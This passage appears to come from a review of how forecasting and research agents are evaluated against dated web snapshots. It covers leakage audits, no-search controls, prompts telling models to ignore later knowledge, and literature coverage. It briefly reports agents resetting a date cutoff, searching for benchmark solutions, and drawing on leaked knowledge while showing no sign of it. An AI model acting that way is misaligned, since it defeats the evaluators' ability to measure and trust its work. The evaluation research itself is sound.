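*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) tests forecasting on hundreds of questions with known outcomes, each with tens of thousands of stored web pages. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the system ranks results with live Google search but returns only pages saved before the outcome.

*Bench to the Future* acknowledges that this ranking reflects what is relevant today rather than at the cutoff. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge the same about RetroSearch, but they assumed the effect was minimal and took no steps to prevent it.

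Relying on a live search engine also makes the tool less useful over time. The tool can return only pages that are both in the store and in Google's current results. As newer pages take the top places, fewer results have a stored copy, so the agent gets a shorter list. A stored page that has dropped out of Google's index will not appear. An agent tested next year may therefore see different pages for the same query, even though the stored text has not changed.

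Wildman and colleagues report that forecasts made from stored pages gave results comparable to forecasts made with the internet while the questions were still open. The internet forecasts could not benefit from leaked outcomes, because the outcomes did not exist yet. If the stored pages had leaked many outcomes, the forecasts made from them should have looked much better than the internet forecasts. A smaller leak could still go unnoticed if pages missing from the stored copy lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

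*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions and a frozen collection of 15 million documents that agents search offline. A third edition followed the same year. FutureSearch uses it to compare versions of its own forecasting agent, because a past live tournament can't be rerun with an old prompt.

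The questions in the third edition have changed since its release. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* lists 1,907 questions, of which 392 ask for a number. FutureSearch now lists 2,386, but only 371 of them ask for a number, so the builders must have removed or reclassified some questions as well as added others. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even if the stored web is the same.

In *FutureSim* (2026), the cutoff moves forward during the run. Agents forecast 330 questions that resolved between 1 January and 28 March 2026, and they can read only news articles published up to the current simulated date. The articles are stored in folders by date, which agents can browse with ordinary file commands. Because access depends on the publication date, agents could read an update too early if the builders saved an article after its publisher had updated it.

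### Scores on stored and live pages

Bosse and colleagues ran the same agents on live and stored pages, with two runs per task in each condition. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live pages | Stored pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
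| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the eleven agents scored lower on stored pages, and the average fell from 0.385 to 0.354 (about 8%). The agents' ranking stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (calculated from the table). A stored web of this kind can separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is less reliable for close comparisons. For example, non-thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet was three points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on live pages and seven points behind on stored ones. With 89 tasks and two runs each, some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

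Bosse and colleagues collected all the results within two months, so the live web had little time to diverge from the stored copy. The comparison mainly measures what agents lose through missing pages. It does not test whether stored pages prevent leakage, because little later information existed to leak.

The models are also old. Bosse and colleagues think more capable agents will probably follow more predictable paths to the answer, so missing pages would matter less. They concede that such an agent might instead find a route through pages the crawl didn't collect, and a test on the stored web would then not show its success.

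### OWE-Bench's web snapshot

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses the stored web with the most thorough published checks. The test has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and agents get between 4 and 18 hours for each. They can search the web as it was on 1 October 2026. A search returns up to ten results with short excerpts, and a fetch returns a page's stored text from the cutoff or earlier. If no such text exists, the tool does not fetch the live page. Each run allows 50 searches and 100 page requests.

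The agent works in an isolated environment with no network access, and the web tools run outside it. The tools attach the cutoff date to every request and never show it to the agent, so the agent cannot reset the date, as Xian and colleagues' agents tended to do. Hiding the date would not work in a forecasting test, because the agent needs it to interpret phrases like "by the end of next month".

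The snapshot also protects the test after publication. Cole and colleagues release all the tasks and the records of the agents' runs, which could easily contaminate later runs with open search. They therefore require anyone who runs the test with search to use a snapshot from before the release. Some agents searched for solutions to the test, but the snapshot returned none.

For the stored pages, Cole and colleagues cite Exa Snapshot, a service from the search company Exa. Exa announced it as a research preview on 17 September 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). It returns results from the web as of a chosen date and time, using page versions that span two decades. Developers set the date with the `snapshotAsOf` parameter, separately for search and for page contents. An evaluator who set it only for search might get old results with current page text, so it matters that OWE-Bench's tools set the cutoff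 on every request.

The same changelog shows why an evaluator should test a date limit rather than trust it. In April 2026, Exa retired two older parameters that limited results by crawl date. Requests that used them still worked, but Exa ignored the limit without warning. The company added warnings about ignored parameters only in October.

### Four checks on the snapshot

In one check, searches of the snapshot service returned none of 1,100 objects created after the search cutoffs. If those objects were typical of later material, the service is unlikely to return more than about 0.3% of such material. The date limit therefore works on items known to be too new, but pages in the results may still contain later text.

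An audit of the returned content found material that was either from after the cutoff or impossible to date in 3 of 300 sessions of searching for research papers (1%) and 1 of 300 sessions of searching for code libraries (0.3%). These samples are too small to tell the two rates apart, and the true rate for papers could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. Some of the undatable content may also have been from before the cutoff and therefore harmless.

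The paper searches are the part of the audit most relevant to research agents, and a rate near 1% is low enough for most purposes. But a test that runs each of 26 tasks eight times has 208 runs per model, so an evaluator could expect about two of them to be affected if each run were like one audited session.

As a forecasting check, Cole and colleagues also had a model predict the outcomes of 150 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. With search results from the snapshot, the model was as accurate as the market price at each question's cutoff. With results filtered only by publication date, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score, which measures squared forecasting error.

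The last check tested the ranking on matched pairs of items that looked similar at the cutoff but differed in how prominent they later became. Search over the snapshot ranked the papers and software packages that later became prominent slightly higher, by about as much as live search does. Using stored pages therefore removes later text but does not seem to reduce ranking bias.

### What a comparison with the market price can show

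A contract on Polymarket pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. The price reflects what many traders knew at the time, and anyone who spots a clear error can profit by correcting it. If a model's forecasts are much more accurate than the market's over many questions, the model may well have seen information that the traders did not have.

The model beat the market only when it used the date filter, not the snapshot, which is stronger evidence of leakage than beating the market alone. Prices can be wrong, especially on questions that few people trade, but neither those errors nor the model's forecasting skill can easily explain the difference between the two conditions. If the model had remembered the outcomes from its training data, it should have beaten the market in both.

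It is harder to conclude anything from a match. The model's lead over the market, G, can be written as:

G = a + l − m

Here a is the lead the model would have with complete evidence from before the cutoff and no leaks, l is what it gains from leaks, and m is what it loses because pages are missing. A model that would trail the market by 0.03 without leaks would match it if leaks improved its score by 0.03. Its result would then look the same as that of a model that is as good as the market and sees no leaks.

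The equation also affects how to read the figure of 0.052. Moving from the date filter to the snapshot lowers l, but it can also raise m, because some pages with useful old evidence may have no stored copy. Part of the lead could therefore have been lost because the snapshot lacks legitimate evidence.

Sample size also limits the check. Liptay and colleagues report that they can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score with 1,417 questions. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so with 150 similar questions they could detect differences of about 0.012, and a leak with a smaller effect would probably go unnoticed.

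The model might also match the market by copying the price from its search results. The match would then be little evidence of what else the search returned. Wang, Wang and Deng block prediction-market sites in their own forecasting test, which prevents the most direct form of copying.

An evaluator could run a cleaner check by having a model forecast still-open questions with live search, storing the web at the same time, and repeating the forecasts from the stored pages once the outcomes are known. The first forecasts cannot draw on leaked outcomes, so any later improvement would suggest leakage, as long as the model and its instructions stayed the same. This takes months, rather than giving a result at once as a test on resolved questions does.

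El Lahib and colleagues recommended frozen snapshots after their audit of date filters but did not test any. The OWE-Bench check partly tests that recommendation, and its result favours the snapshot. However, the check concerns events that people bet on, and news sites cover these heavily and update their coverage often. For scientific findings, the audit of paper searches is more direct evidence.

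### Public web archives as a source

FutureSearch could crawl pages for each forecasting question because it knew the question before the outcome. An evaluator who builds a test from a published paper usually learns the question only after the answer is public, when it is too late to capture the web as it was before. The evaluator needs a copy that someone else made earlier for general purposes, either a commercial one such as Exa's or a public archive.

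Public archives have large gaps. Bosse and colleagues found that Common Crawl supplied some useful pages but was often incomplete on its own, because many important sites, including most news sources, block its crawler. This makes research on current events difficult. Missing news matters less for scientific tasks, but publishers' sites can also block crawlers.

An archive may also lack a capture of a page from near the cutoff date. If the page was captured only in January and September and the cutoff is in August, the agent gets the January text. These gaps are likely to be longest for obscure pages that crawlers rarely visit, such as a small laboratory's project site.

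Content that a page loads on request is even harder to preserve. A saved copy of a data portal may contain the search form but not the records behind it. RetroSearch offers only static text, and Bosse and colleagues list as a limitation that agents cannot click links or use page controls. An archived page may also combine files that a crawler saved on different days, so a chart on an old page can come from a later capture. Serving only the main text avoids this problem but omits the chart.

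The Wayback Machine, the best-known public archive, is mainly useful to an agent that already has an address. Anysite's */wayback/snapshots/search*, a commercial tool for looking up its captures, takes a page address, a host or a whole domain. It returns each capture's time, link, server status code and content digest. An evaluator can use the status code to avoid captures of error pages, and the digest to check whether two captures differ. But an agent that wants to know what people had written about sycophancy in language models by 2023 needs to search by topic.

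An evaluator who wants to search archived pages as of a past date has to index their text or use a live engine's ranking. An archive stores pages, but not the queries and clicks that search engines use to rank them, so nobody can recover the results a researcher would have seen on a given day. Indexing the text with BM25 at least keeps a page's later popularity from affecting its rank.

A web archive adds little for papers, since arXiv already keeps dated versions. It is more useful for related material such as software documentation, project pages and codebooks, which usually have no public version history. Li and colleagues use the Wayback Machine for this purpose in BioStudyBench.

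## Scores with no search, dated search and open search

If an agent scores N with no search, D with dated search and O with open search on the same tasks, the total gain from open search splits into two parts:

O − N = (D − N) + (O − D)

The first part, D − N, is the net effect of earlier work, including any harm from distracting results. The second part, O − D, is the effect of everything the restricted tool left out. That can include older material as well as later work, so a large O − D does not prove that the agent looked up answers.

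### Proofs with and without the literature

Miao and colleagues ran all three conditions on the 51 proof tasks in ResearchProofBench, keeping the agent, model settings and grading the same. Their agent, PACE, runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. It records which intermediate results it has established and under what assumptions, and it re-checks them when it changes its approach.

In the dated runs, the agent's only tool was a search that returned abstracts of arXiv papers from before the task's cutoff. A private token identified the task to the search service, so the agent could not change the cutoff through its queries. The service ran outside the agent's workspace. The agent had no browser and could not download files, so it could not read the full papers. The service also saved each result and returned the saved copy if the agent repeated a query.

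GPT-6 Astra graded the proofs. Each task has 6 to 17 checkpoints, with weights that add up to 100. The grader scores three claims per checkpoint from 0 to 4, and a claim that relies on an unproved step cannot get full marks. The grader also deducts 3, 10 or 30 points for further gaps. The proof score is the average over all tasks. An incomplete proof can still score well. For example, a proof that half establishes every claim scores 50 without fully proving any of them. Miao and colleagues therefore also count complete proofs, which establish the whole theorem by any valid route.

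| Measure | No search | Dated search | Open search | Dated minus none | Open minus dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof score | 70.28 | 75.16 | 80.82 | 4.88 | 5.66 |
| Checkpoints fully proved, by weight | 54.55% | 60.75% | 68.90% | 6.20 points | 8.15 points |
| Complete proofs | 18 (35.29%) | 20 (39.22%) | 29 (56.86%) | 2 tasks | 9 tasks |

Moving from no search to dated search and from dated search to open search raised the proof score by almost equal amounts, but nine of the eleven additional complete proofs came only with open search. Looking up published proofs would produce this pattern, since they contain every step, including the ones an agent would otherwise miss.

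Older papers could produce it too, because the open-search runs also let the agent read full texts instead of abstracts and search the whole web instead of arXiv. Abstracts rarely state a theorem's exact conditions, and many standard results in optimization are in textbooks or journals. Some of the nine proofs may have needed only a lemma from a years-old paper.

A fourth condition, with the full text of papers from before the cutoff, would separate these explanations. If agents completed 26 proofs in that condition, for example, the source papers and other later work would account for a net gain of only three. Evaluators could also check the logs to see which newly completed proofs drew on the source paper.

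Even with the open web, the agent failed to complete 22 of the 51 proofs. The grading rules limit how much search can help, because citing the theorem does not count as proving it.

The sample is also small. Each condition has one graded proof per task, so the two extra proofs with dated search could easily be due to chance. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the nine-task gap is about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Comparing the same tasks across conditions would be a more sensitive test.

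The way the agent organized its work affected scores more than access to the old abstracts did. PACE scored 70.28 without search, while Iteris, the best of the other systems, scored 68.05 with dated search and the same underlying model. Part of PACE's no-search score may come from memory, because Miao and colleagues favoured recent source papers but did not require them to be newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

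### Medical conclusions with and without a filter

Jung and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SciConBench, their test built from Cochrane reviews. In the filtered condition, SciConHarness blocked Cochrane material and later publications but left the rest of the web open. Agents could read full pages, which ResearchProofBench's search tool doesn't allow, so the filtered and open conditions were more alike.

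To score a conclusion, language models split it into single facts and compare these with the review. Precision depends on the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the facts in the review authors' conclusions that the agent covered. The two combine into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

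Jung and colleagues submitted the review authors' own conclusions as answers to 100 questions. These scored 0.95, so a good answer can get a high score.

The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff among the first three models in the table. The other four are open-weight models with no published cutoffs, so their training data may include some of the reviews. Kimi K3 answered only 100 of the questions.

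| Model | No tools | Filtered tools | Open tools | Filtered minus none | Open minus filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 | −0.032 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 | 0.006 | 0.085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 | −0.045 | 0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.326 | 0.445 | 0.010 | 0.119 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.320 | 0.469 | 0.022 | 0.149 |
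| Kimi K3 | 0.311 | 0.308 | 0.338 | −0.003 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.228 | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.020 | 0.141 |

Open tools raised F1 by an average of 0.081 across the seven models, while filtered tools lowered it by an average of 0.003. The filter removed nearly all the benefit of search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is typical, gaining 0.091 with open tools and 0.006 with filtered ones.

This is stronger evidence of answer lookup than the ResearchProofBench result, because the filter removes mostly the reviews themselves and material derived from them. It is still not a pure measure of lookup, because the filter also blocks some legitimate pages that mention Cochrane, as well as later trials that a present-day researcher would want to read.

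Agents built for deep research lost even more. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 with open tools but 0.337 with filtered ones. This agent always searches, so it has no score without tools, and how much the filtered search contributed to the 0.337 is unknown.

The open scores are also far below 0.95, although the answer was online. They therefore show how much an agent gained from the available answers, which may be much less than it could have gained. A more capable agent might gain more from the same leak, so an evaluator cannot assume that the gap will stay the same for newer models.

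In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models with the filter on. They used a different set of 185 reviews, published between July 2025 and September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 0.324, and the lowest score was 0.299. The new set does not seem much easier, since Kimi K3 scored 0.323 on it and 0.308 on the old one.

Some of the newer models could have seen many of these reviews in training. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, although it scored only 0.312. Without runs that exclude tools, it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Sol's lead comes from better use of search, better reasoning or better memory.

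### Why filtered search can do worse than none

Three of the seven models in the table scored lower with filtered search than without tools. Only Gemini 3 Pro's drop exceeds 0.037, the smallest difference that Jung and colleagues expected to detect reliably on 268 questions. The other two drops could be due to chance, though the threshold is only a rough guide here because they calculated it for comparing two models.

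The filter explains only part of Gemini's loss. The model's score fell from 0.239 to 0.213 with open tools, before any filtering, so using the tools seems to have hurt its answers.

For the other models, the benefit of filtered search is hard to see from F1 alone. Recall rose for six of the seven, so they covered more of the reviews' conclusions, but precision fell for all seven. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 0.382 to 0.408 while its precision fell from 0.366 to 0.294, and its answers grew by nearly half, from about 613 tokens to 893. An agent that has read several studies has more to report, and any fact the review does not support lowers precision, even if it is true.

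However, many of the additional errors are real. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found synthesis failures in 18. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, or gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. In six logs, agents chose sources poorly, such as by using older studies instead of better recent ones.

A failed search can also make an agent abandon a correct guess. This seems to have happened when *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp-Plus with only the distractor documents left to search. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, but only 6.2% with the distractors. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

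The way the agents searched may explain this. In the search logs, more than half of the queries came from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. The agents were mostly looking for support for something they already suspected, and they often dropped it when they found none. Even when an agent retrieved a supporting document, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

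This is an extreme case, because a good date restriction leaves plenty of relevant literature. But it affects how to read both parts of the decomposition. A small or negative D − N can mean that the agent handles search results badly, even if the literature is useful. And some of O − D may come from pages that confirmed what the model already believed rather than pages that gave it a new answer.

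### What models can answer without searching

Even with a perfect date restriction, an agent could still rely on memory or guess. *Glasseek* (2026), which describes how to train and test search agents, examines what models know without retrieval by running them without web access or local files.

Li and colleagues built the same control into BioStudyBench. Each model attempted every task both with the full environment and with only the question and the answer format. A model passes a task if its main estimate falls inside the source paper's 95% confidence interval. If the paper reports only an association, the model's answer must match its direction and statistical significance.

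| Model | Passed without data or tools | Passed with both | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% | 54.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% | 54.6 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% | 50.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% | 32.0 |

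The gains are large, with access to data correcting between 69% and 84% of each model's earlier errors. But they do not show what the literature contributed, because the agents received the data, programming tools and literature search together. Li and colleagues would need a third run with data but no literature to measure that.

The scores without data are surprisingly high for findings published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, especially since Li and colleagues had tried to avoid guessable tasks. Before choosing the 25 tasks, they showed GPT-6 Sol only the question from each of 2,131 candidate papers and gave low priority to findings it predicted correctly.

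That screening step also shows how predictable new findings are. GPT-6 Sol matched the direction and significance of 83% of the non-null findings (those where the paper reported an effect). Its numerical guess fell inside the paper's confidence interval 52% of the time. Memorization does not seem to explain this. The model reported 85% of the findings as unfamiliar, but it still matched 81% of the non-null findings in that group. The match rate was also nearly the same for papers from July, August and September, whereas leaked training data should have helped most with the earliest.

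The model succeeded partly because it predicted an effect for almost every finding. This was usually right, since about 94% of the findings that Li and colleagues could score for direction and significance were non-null. When the paper found no effect, the model was correct only 16% of the time and wrongly predicted a significant effect 61% of the time.

A test with few null findings therefore rewards an agent for assuming that whatever it studies has an effect. Null findings make it easier to tell analysis from guessing, but few are available. Predictability also varies by data source. GPT-6 Sol matched 87% of non-null findings from the much-studied NHANES survey and 62% of those from genetic studies that use inherited variants to test for causes.

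Answers to questions about obscure recent facts are much harder to guess. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. They excluded widely reported events and any question that a person could solve within 30 minutes. All 11 models scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it. The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on the older BrowseComp, even though people solved about the same share of questions on the two tests (31% and 30%).

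Nearly all of a model's score on *LiveBrowseComp* must therefore come from search, but up to half of a BioStudyBench score could come from informed guessing. Both tests use information from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so recency cannot explain the difference. The likely effect of a well-studied risk factor is easier to infer from general knowledge than an obscure name or number is. Tests built from published research will usually have the more guessable kind of answer.

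### Telling a model to forget

New source papers are scarce, and they become less useful as models train on later data. A simpler option would be to use an old paper and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of question, and counted the instruction as successful when it moved the model's answer towards what was known before that date.

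Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier year worked about 82.5% of the time for direct facts, such as who was president of the United States in 2022. It worked about 70.0% of the time for words whose meaning had changed. For example, a model set to 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The instruction worked for only 19.2% of questions where a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

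Research tasks mostly resemble the third kind. An agent asked to propose a method as of 2018 may never mention a later paper, but its knowledge of which methods later worked can still guide its choice.

Reasoning models did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them, and DeepSeek-V3 on about 14%. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the results further by having the model restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On a stricter measure, which requires the right answer rather than just a different one, this raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it only to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up events after the cutoff while reasoning.

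With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the indirect questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second, which kept only questions that every model could answer without a cutoff. Success rates evidently depend a good deal on how researchers choose and format the questions. Even the best method failed on about a third of the indirect questions for GPT-4o.

A changed answer is also weak evidence that the model has stopped using what it knows. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured forecasting accuracy instead. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared their accuracy on questions resolved before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models should have been equally accurate on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the accuracy gap.

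Differences in question difficulty could explain part of the remaining gap. To check this, the researchers looked at questions resolved in late 2024, mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have known about, their scores were similar, at 0.23 and 0.21, so leaked knowledge is the more likely explanation.

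The reasoning models made no explicit reference to later information in 98.8% of their written explanations. Yet they had a larger gap than the other models, 0.097 compared with 0.067, when all the models had to reason before answering. An evaluator who checks only for such references would wrongly conclude that the instruction had worked.

### Controls a fair test should report

These results make the no-search run the most important control, because without it nobody can tell what either kind of search added. Where possible, an evaluator should report all three conditions for the same agent and tasks, with results for each task, because an average can hide that search helps with some tasks and hurts with others. If the dated tool returns only abstracts, the evaluator also needs a run with the full text of older papers before attributing the remaining gap between dated and open search to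 lookup.

The report should give each source paper's first public date next to each model's knowledge cutoff, and should give scores on null findings separately, since a good guesser will mostly fail on them. For papers older than the cutoff, a targeted test of memory is more useful than an instruction to forget. Kim and colleagues' agents look for earlier papers that could inspire a project. To measure how much of the answer the model could reproduce from training, they gave it the source paper's title and abstract, without any tools, and had it name up to 30 such papers.

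They also deliberately leaked the source paper's bibliography to the agent to get an upper bound on the effect of any answer leak. Most tests lack such an upper bound, so readers cannot tell whether a gap of a few points between dated and open search is a small part of the possible effect or nearly all of it.

Evaluators should publish the search queries, the pages retrieved and the measured error rate of any filter. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same isolated environment. They also point out that many commercial agents return only a finished summary and a list of links, so it is hard to tell whether the agent's search returned the answer.

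Finally, a fair test needs enough tasks and repeated runs to detect a difference of the size it reports. BioStudyBench runs each task three times, but it has only 25 tasks, so each accounts for four percentage points. For some models, the standard deviation of the pass rate across repeats was more than ten points, which is larger than the gain in proof score that PACE got from dated search.

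## What a dated literature leaves out of real research

A dated literature is realistic if an agent can find, read and use what a researcher had on the cutoff date. But the agent may never find a paper that is in the collection, may get only the abstract, or may read the whole paper and still lack the code it needs to apply the method.

Whether an agent finds a paper can depend on small details of the search tool. Borthwick found that the tool for PaperFindingBench returns full results for a topic alone, but nothing when the query is worded as a request, such as "Could you suggest research that investigates" the topic. An agent that didn't work this out might conclude that nobody had studied the subject. The choice of retriever also matters, as the BrowseComp-Plus results showed.

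### What the restriction takes away

The agents in ResearchProofBench can read abstracts but not full papers. Miao and colleagues describe how a prover uses a published theorem H(v) ⇒ C(v), where H is the hypotheses and C the conclusion. To reach a goal ψ(u), the prover has to find a substitution v = θ(u), prove H(θ(u)) in the new setting, and then derive ψ(u) from C(θ(u)). An abstract often gives a rough version of C and little of H, so the agent may learn that a useful theorem exists without being able to apply it.

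Older work is often missing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests a system for checking whether a mathematical result is new, examined cases where authors had withdrawn a paper because someone had already proved its result. Most of the earlier proofs were in journals from before 1991, the year arXiv began, and the searchable collections did not contain them. Adding an index of journals going back to 1826 did not fill the gap. A mathematician with a good library could still have found some of these proofs.

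A collection of papers also leaves out code. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, cites an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. The best agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced 15% of the papers for which it had no code. The two sets of papers differ, so these results don't fairly compare people with agents, but they suggest that removing a repository the original researchers could use makes a task much harder.

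The text of a paper often doesn't make up for missing code. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports that papers gave sufficient detail about code development only 37.3% of the time. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature*, 11 of which left out information needed to determine a unique path from the data to the result. A researcher can often fill such gaps from the supplementary material or by writing to the authors. An agent working from a snapshot can use the supplements if the evaluator includes them, but it can't write to the authors.

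Colleagues are also a source of negative results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* argues that publication turns a branching process into a tidy story and drops the failed experiments, so other groups repeat them. Lifting the date restriction would not recover these failures, because they were never published. But a researcher with years in a field has heard about many of them in conversation, so even an agent with every paper from before the cutoff lacks information that researcher had.

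Li and colleagues also remove every list of citing papers, which is safe but excludes more than necessary. If the cutoff is in August 2026, an agent should be able to find a 2023 paper through the 2019 paper it cites. AstaBench excludes too little because, according to Borthwick, its tools filter search results by date but not lists of citing papers. Checking each citing paper's date would keep those published before the cutoff and remove the rest, as long as the dates are right.

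### A measure of coverage

An evaluator can estimate how much of the literature a snapshot retains by checking it against the source paper's own references:

coverage(p, S) = |R(p) ∩ S| / |R(p)|

Here S is the snapshot and R(p) is the set of works that source paper p cites and that were public before the cutoff. The paper's authors evidently had these works, so any work missing from S is a real loss.

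*RWGBench* (2026), which tests how well models write the related-work section of a paper, reports a similar measurement. It searched a corpus of 1,091,394 papers for the citations in the related-work sections of 40,108 papers and found an average of 58.2% per paper, even after missing papers were added from arXiv. Some of the rest may be in the corpus under a title that did not match, but the figure shows that a very large collection can still lack much of what a typical paper cites. Coverage is 97.9% for the 100 papers in the test itself.

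*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether models share researchers' judgment about ideas, uses the references of survey articles instead, following citations outward to collect the literature of four areas. For one area, code generation, filtering a database by keyword found only a small fraction of the surveys' references. Many of the papers a field builds on don't use the field's name, so a snapshot assembled by keyword can look complete but omit them.

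Suppose a paper on AI alignment cites 50 works, including two that came out after the cutoff and that the authors added in a revision. That leaves 48 in R(p). The snapshot was built from arXiv.

| Kind of work | Cited and public before the cutoff | Record in the snapshot | Full text in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34 | 31 | 22 |
| Forum and blog posts | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Code and datasets | 5 | 0 | 0 |
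| All | 48 | 31 (65%) | 22 (46%) |

An evaluator who counted only papers would report 91% coverage, compared with 65% for all the works and 46% for those the agent could read in full. Reporting the rows separately is more useful than giving any single figure because it shows what to add.

The measure counts every reference equally, although a paper may depend heavily on two works and mention the other 46 in passing. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which two. Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro entire finished papers with their bibliographies and asked it which earlier works had inspired them. On average, it named only 32.2% of the works the papers' authors credited for their central question.

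Coverage also misses work that the authors read but did not cite, including approaches they tried and abandoned. Kim and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much useful work lies outside the reference list. The source paper cited 95.5% of the works that its authors marked as helpful for the project's central question, but only 56.4% of those marked as helpful for questions about a particular subfield. The uncited works include papers that the authors had never seen but thought could have helped, so these figures don't show how much the authors read without citing. The authors also made these judgments after finishing their projects, when they knew what had worked.

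Finally, a builder can reach nearly full coverage by adding everything the source papers cite, as Kim and colleagues did. High coverage then shows only that the builder followed the reference lists. A better check for such a snapshot would be how well it covers the references of a survey article that wasn't used to build it.

### Alignment research as a test case

AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is hard to cover with a dated literature because much of the work never becomes a paper. Researchers also publish on laboratory blogs, in code repositories, on the public discussion site LessWrong, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research.

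In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) sorted articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv into five groups by subject. One group, "alignment foundations", covers the field's conceptual and formal groundwork. It contained most of the seminal work, and most of its articles were on the Alignment Forum. The balance may have shifted since 2022, but an agent limited to papers would still miss much of this early work.

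New results can also appear only in forum posts. *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes a LessWrong post of 28 August 2026 in which Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues studied activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They found that the oracles perform significantly worse without a safe base model. An agent asked in September to design an audit with activation oracles would need to know this, but a snapshot of papers would include it only if the researchers had also posted a preprint. The post had 15 points and no comments, so a collection limited to popular posts might leave it out too.

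Even collections meant to cover the whole field tend to favour papers. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started from about 350 papers, gathered about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out those on AI safety. They warn that this method under-represents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. It also missed two papers from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research, because hardly anyone cites their arXiv versions.

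### Archives of alignment writing

The broadest existing archive is the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which grew out of Kirchner and colleagues' project. It holds 14,271 documents from arXiv, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, laboratory blogs and other sources. Each document has a publication date, and some also have a last-modified date. The dataset doesn't include earlier versions of documents. It gives the number of comments on a post but not the comments themselves.

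The copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* that its volunteer maintainers host on Hugging Face is also old. In August 2024, its newest files were nine months old. In a 2026 comment on the post about the database of papers, the main maintainer confirmed that the copy was out of date and added that the collection software still did not fetch comments.

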